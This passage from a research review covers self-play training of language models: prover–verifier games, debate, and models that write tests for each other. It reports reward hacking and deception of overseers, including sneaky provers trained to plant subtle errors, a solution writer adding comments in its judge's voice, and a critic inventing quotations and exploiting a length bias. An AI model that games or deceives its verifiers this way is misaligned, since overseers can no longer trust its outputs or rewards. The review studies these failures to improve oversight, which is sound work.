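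Pu and colleagues' own results are the best evidence for this diagnosis. In their fully grounded run with a strict gate, the solver learned quickly for 160 steps, improved more slowly on stored problems until about step 440, and then stalled. In the strictly gated run with neither reward grounded, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were still entering the pool late in training. Wrong answers and invalid programs cannot explain a stall in a system that excludes both. Loosening the gate did not help, so the solver needed better problems rather than just more of them.

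The repair experiments used the same 900 reference bugs in two ways, which separates the effect of new data from the effect of a better reward. Adding the bugs to the solver's training raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, using them only in the proposer's reward raised it to 30.9%, and doing both raised it to 36.1%. If the solver had lacked only realistic examples, adding the bugs to its training should have achieved most of the gain from doing both. Training only the solver, with the reference bugs mixed in and the proposer frozen, reached 27.9%.

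INFUSER's researchers made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base. The table shows gains over the original model.

| Training | Mathematics and physics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks, frozen 8B proposer | +2.6 | +6.0 |
| Textbooks, frozen 32B proposer | +3.3 | +7.5 |
| The 800 reference questions, no proposer | +6.1 | +5.8 |
| INFUSER | +7.2 | about +7.2 |

For general reasoning, a larger proposer that knows more did as well as one that adapts to the solver. In mathematics and physics, having the right target mattered more than the proposer's size. Each row is a single run, and INFUSER's gain in those subjects averaged only 5.4 points over three runs, so it may not beat direct training on the 800 questions. But direct training led to memorisation. The directly trained model scored 86.5% on the 800 questions and 38.4% on 9,038 others from the same source, while INFUSER scored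 41.9% and 39.2% on the same two sets.

Chen and colleagues observe in their survey of self-improvement work that systems improve more when their outside checks are stronger, from a model's opinion of its own work (the weakest) to formal proof checkers (the strongest). This fits the filtering diagnosis, but tasks with strong checks also tend to offer a large supply of new problems, and the two effects cannot be separated using the survey alone. A direct test would start from a gated, grounded run that has stalled and make one change at a time: new documents for the proposer, a larger solver, or a reward based on the solver's progress. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems when a run stalls, but they did not try it.

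## Prover–verifier training and tests with human judges

Interpreters and proof checkers can check answers to only some of the questions people ask language models. For the rest, another model or a person has to act as the verifier. Training a prover to convince a fallible verifier also rewards it for exploiting the verifier's mistakes, so training succeeds only if the prover improves and the verifier remains hard to fool.

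### Right answers that people struggle to check

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct final answers to grade-school math problems. The model became much more accurate, but it began working through each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable.

To measure the effect on readers, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They could reliably judge solutions from the original model, but were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

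### A prover and a much smaller verifier

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was the game with helpful and sneaky provers. They expanded a public problem set with 100,000 synthetic problems and split it in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. In the main runs, the verifier's pretraining used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's.

The prover and verifier return to their original weights at the start of every round, and only the verifier's training data changes. The data mixes solutions from the original model with equal shares of solutions from each earlier round's prover. Half of each prover's solutions are correct. The verifier learns to score a correct solution above an incorrect one to the same problem.

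This mixture makes the verifier's training resemble fictitious play, because the verifier responds to every prover so far and not just the latest. Each prover, however, trains only against the newest verifier. As in fictitious play, the newest strategy may still be easy to beat, so a verifier that handles every earlier prover can lose to the next one.

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover:

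- **Signed reward.** The system subtracts the group's average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution with an above-average score earns the difference if it fits the prover's role (correct if helpful, incorrect if sneaky) and loses the same amount if it does not. All other solutions earn −1.
- **Gated reward.** A solution that fits the role earns its verifier score, and any other solution earns −2.
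- **Score only.** There are no roles, and every solution earns its verifier score.

Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions to one problem, with an average score of 0.5.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed | Gated | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Correct | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Under the gated reward, a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not, as the equilibrium theorem requires. The signed reward violates this condition because the unconvincing correct solution in the third row earns less than the convincing incorrect one above it. Training nevertheless worked better with the signed reward, and the main results use it.

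### Progress from round to round

Within each round, both provers became steadily more convincing to the verifier. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose but dipped towards the end, possibly because it shares its weights with the sneaky prover. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote incorrect solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers stopped the round at that point, which the sneaky prover took more training steps to reach in later rounds.

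The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. In an early solution about a lemonade stand, it rambled about the seller's relatives before giving a wrong answer. In a later one, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon. The only mistake in the reasoning is calculating 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. GPT-4 graded each piece of the sneaky solutions. Over the rounds, the average piece became more valid, but the worst piece in each solution stayed clearly wrong.

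The sneaky prover shared weights with the helpful one, which might have held it back and made the verifier look stronger than it was. The researchers therefore trained separate attackers against each round's verifier, one with each of the three rewards. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. When verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attacker fooled any verifier after the initial round's within 8,000 steps. When they had a thousandth, two of the three attackers kept succeeding until round 4. These tests measure how much training it takes to find a new exploit, and an attacker with more training compute might still find one.

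The verifier's size made little difference to training between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but at a ten-thousandth training became unstable. One prover trained against a verifier this small was asked for the age of a girl's father. It wrote line after line about "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the provers trained with it wrote solutions that were accurate but hard to read.

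Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They did not tune the settings separately for each size, so poor settings could also be a cause.

Under the gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again from round 5. The fall means that a later verifier was easier to fool, which could be a sign of cycling, but the researchers attribute it to the provers' styles. The two provers quickly adopted distinct styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style without learning to check the mathematics.

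They tested this by training a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. It could do so throughout training under the gated reward, but under the signed reward it succeeded only in the early rounds and was close to chance by the last. This suggests a poor training signal, although ruling out cycling would require testing old provers against new verifiers.

The score-only version is close to ordinary training against a reward model, except that the verifier later learns from the prover's tricks. Each round ran until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. This took longer in later rounds, so the verifiers became more robust to score-only provers. They only sometimes became more robust to attackers trained with the other two rewards.

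### What the human tests found

In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements under the 45-second limit, and each saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers left out four contractors who did no better than chance. They also left out about a third of the problems in each round because a prover always or never solved them.

The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often right. The most important result of the experiment is that learning to satisfy a small model made the solutions clearer to people, even though no human judgements went into the training.

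The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points, with accuracy of roughly 60% instead of 80%. The real tax may be smaller for two reasons. The prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, and stopping the correctness-only model's training earlier would have made that model less accurate but easier to read.

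The evidence on deception is much weaker. The finding that people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds comes from a pilot study with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they could have improved with practice or become tired, and fatigue alone could explain the decline. The human results for the equal-sized verifier and for the score-only reward, which showed no significant change across rounds, also come from this pilot. The main study used only honest attempts, some of them mistaken, so it did not test whether people could resist a prover trained to mislead them.

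All of this depended on an answer key, for the verifier's training data as well as the prover's reward.

### Separating the answer from its explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and another rewrite its work as a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution for a smaller verifier, and has to keep the solver's final answer even if that answer is wrong. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and argues for a different one.

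The experiment used Llama 2 7B for the solver and translators, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for the verifier. These are the accuracies on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost none of the accuracy was lost. This is largely due to the design, since copying an answer is much easier than finding one. The tax is gone only if the translations are as easy to check as the ordinary game's solutions, and Kim and Lee ran no human tests. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured. The sneaky translator also needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but two rounds are too few to show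 that the verifier would stay robust.

The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score. Here too, training needed correct answers.

Their reward may also be counterproductive when the solver is wrong. The translator should ideally make the error easy to see, and the reward subtracts points for an above-average verifier score, but it gives −2 for every below-average score. With only four samples per problem, no score can be far enough above the average to lose that much. A plausible account of a wrong answer therefore receives a higher reward than one that exposes the error.

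### Models that write tests for each other

For programming, a verifier can write tests and have a computer run them. Running a test is reliable, but the test may expect the wrong output. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, found this to be a serious weakness in Llama 3.1 8B. When they used the model's own tests to choose among its candidate programs, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 35.0%.

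Sol-Ver trains that model to write both programs and tests, with no human labels. The model generates 103,280 programming problems from snippets of public code and attempts each one several times. If at least one program passes every test, Sol-Ver treats the program and the tests as correct. The model first learns to imitate these programs and tests. It then learns to prefer the programs over ones that failed, and the tests' outputs over others it had considered for the same test.

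One problem asked for the number of whole minutes in a given number of seconds. For 3,781 seconds, the expected answer in the model's tests was 3 after the first iteration, 61 after the second and 63, which is correct, after the third. The table shows the overall results, as percentages, on MBPP and on LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark that uses contest problems.

| | Before | Iteration 1 | Iteration 3 |
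|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP: programs correct | 38.6 | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| MBPP: test outputs correct | 42.7 | 49.5 | 51.8 |
| MBPP: faulty programs accepted | 12.8 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| LiveCodeBench: programs correct | 18.2 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| LiveCodeBench: test outputs correct | 20.1 | 37.1 | 41.5 |
| LiveCodeBench: faulty programs accepted | 20.8 | 19.3 | 18.6 |

Most of the improvement came in the first iteration. The original model generated all the faulty programs in this evaluation, so the falling acceptance rates do not show that the tests would catch the improved model's mistakes.

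Sol-Ver is cooperative in practice, because both roles learn from cases where they agree. This removes the conflict that drives cycling, but it lets a program and its tests share a misunderstanding of the problem. In the first iteration, the model produced a program and tests that agreed for only 45% of problems. Accepting programs that passed only some of their tests gave more data but worse programs, unless the required share was high. For the third iteration, Lin and colleagues required programs to pass tests from both earlier versions of the model. Keeping an old verifier resembles training against a population, but it raised test accuracy by at most 0.1 points over using the newer version alone.

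Other systems put the two roles in conflict. In *ACE* (2026), one model alternates between writing programs and writing inputs meant to expose their weaknesses. The system learns from how the candidate programs behave when they run, so the adversary doesn't have to predict the correct outputs. ACE also uses ground-truth tests, which give it an outside check that Sol-Ver lacks.

*Code-A1* (2026) trains one model to write programs and another to test them. The programmer is rewarded for passing tests and the tester for exposing defects, and the tester can read the program before writing its tests. A single model rewarded for both jobs could write weak tests for its own programs, but a separate tester gets no reward for doing so. The training problems come with correct solutions, and a "Mistake Book" brings back past failures. Replaying these could also limit cycling, like R-Diverse's replay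 of old questions.

*ATGen* (2025) focuses on the tester. Each time the tester produces a test, a second model supplies an incorrect program that passes it, so the tester faces increasingly subtle bugs. As in the plain loop of best responses, each new program responds only to the tester's current behaviour. The tester could therefore forget how to catch earlier bugs unless its training data also includes them.

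### Training models to debate

Most of the systems described so far need correct answers for training. Debate can work without them, because each debater's reward can come entirely from a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested this on questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted. One copy of Llama 3 8B defended the right answer and another the most tempting wrong one.

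The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and kept fixed while the debater trained. At each of the debater's turns, the system generated two speeches and played out the rest of the debate after each. The debater then trained to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The question set included the right answers, but the reward never used them.

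The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other checkpoints, compared with 31% for the model before self-play. The judge also became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Arnesen and colleagues trained another model as a consultant, which argues without an opponent for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The consultant learned to persuade the judge more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

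Averages over all the checkpoints suggest why debate helps:

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| Both consultants together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from seeing a case for both answers. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since the judge did equally well with single-turn debates, in which neither side can reply. Having an opponent may matter more during training, where debaters learned to quote nearly twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself.

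The debaters' win rates under a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o, correlated strongly with those under the first (0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants), so their methods of persuasion were not specific to the judge they had trained against. No humans judged the final tests. The researchers summarised the matches between checkpoints as Elo ratings, which cannot show cycles.

### Debate against a weaker judge

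In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied debate to competition mathematics, with a judge that sees everything the debaters see. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class writes a solution and, in a second role, a critique of it. The judge is the smaller Flash Lite, whose weights stay fixed, and it votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six of the eight votes are in favour, the solution gets a reward of 0.75 and the critique gets 0.25. The researchers used correct answers only to measure the results.

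Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written in the judge's voice. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Meanwhile, the judge's visible reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from correct answers. The 2-point gain from the critic is small, and the researchers warn that their statistics overstate its certainty. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training to avoid a decline.

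Steady win rates in self-play can hide cycling, so Kenton and colleagues also matched solution writers and critics from slightly different points in training, up to 5% of the run apart. Solution writers improved against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics improved for roughly the first quarter. After that the results were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. This is the most direct test for cycling in any of these debate experiments, but comparing only nearby checkpoints would miss a slow cycle, in which a critic's tactic from much earlier starts to work again.

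The game worked only with restrictions on the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains the players. They contrast their result with concurrent work in which solutions became more accurate while the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

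The critic's instructions made little difference. One prompt instructed it to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution. Late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved like a critic told to attack.

The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The critiques then began to include invented quotations and claims that the solution was based on a misreading of the problem. When the solution writer could reply to the critique, the weakened judge became more reliable, and the solutions were almost as accurate as those produced with the normal judge and no reply.

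It is less clear whether the critic has to learn alongside the solution writer. In preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic, so Kenton and colleagues consider joint training essential. But they also describe an experiment that imitated training by picking the best of several outputs, in which optimising the critic as well added little. The answer may depend on how good the fixed critic is. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover–estimator debate and studied misaligned incentives that arose even though the rewards were designed to match the theory.

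### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a way to predict whether a critic will be useful. They did no training and instead used five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, in which one copy of the stronger model solved programming or visual logic problems and another copy agreed or disagreed with the solution.

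Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings, compared with hearing only from the solver, and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Where debate helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the reasoning behind it.

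Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and more capable models tended to meet both conditions. Still, a developer with some labelled problems could check both conditions before an expensive training run. Passing that check would not guarantee success, because training changes how the critic behaves, as the invented quotations show.

### Human and model judges

Developers use small models as judges partly because they are cheaper than people. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions written for a small verifier also became clearer to people. But a debate can affect human and model judges differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the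 debate.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Panels of people, votes weighted | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate made human judges more accurate, but a single consultant did not. Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges, though the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. These model judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had fewer errors to correct and more chances to mislead them.

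The result with human participants is encouraging but modest. They began below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so a debate that only left them unsure would have produced about half of the improvement. The 507 participants were split across five experiments, with roughly a hundred in each. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related topic that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

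These debaters were not trained to win. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to exploit its judge's preference for length, and a debater trained on human verdicts could likewise learn to exploit people's weaknesses. Researchers could test this by having people judge debates from successive stages of a training run, in random order, and measuring whether their accuracy falls as the debaters become more persuasive.
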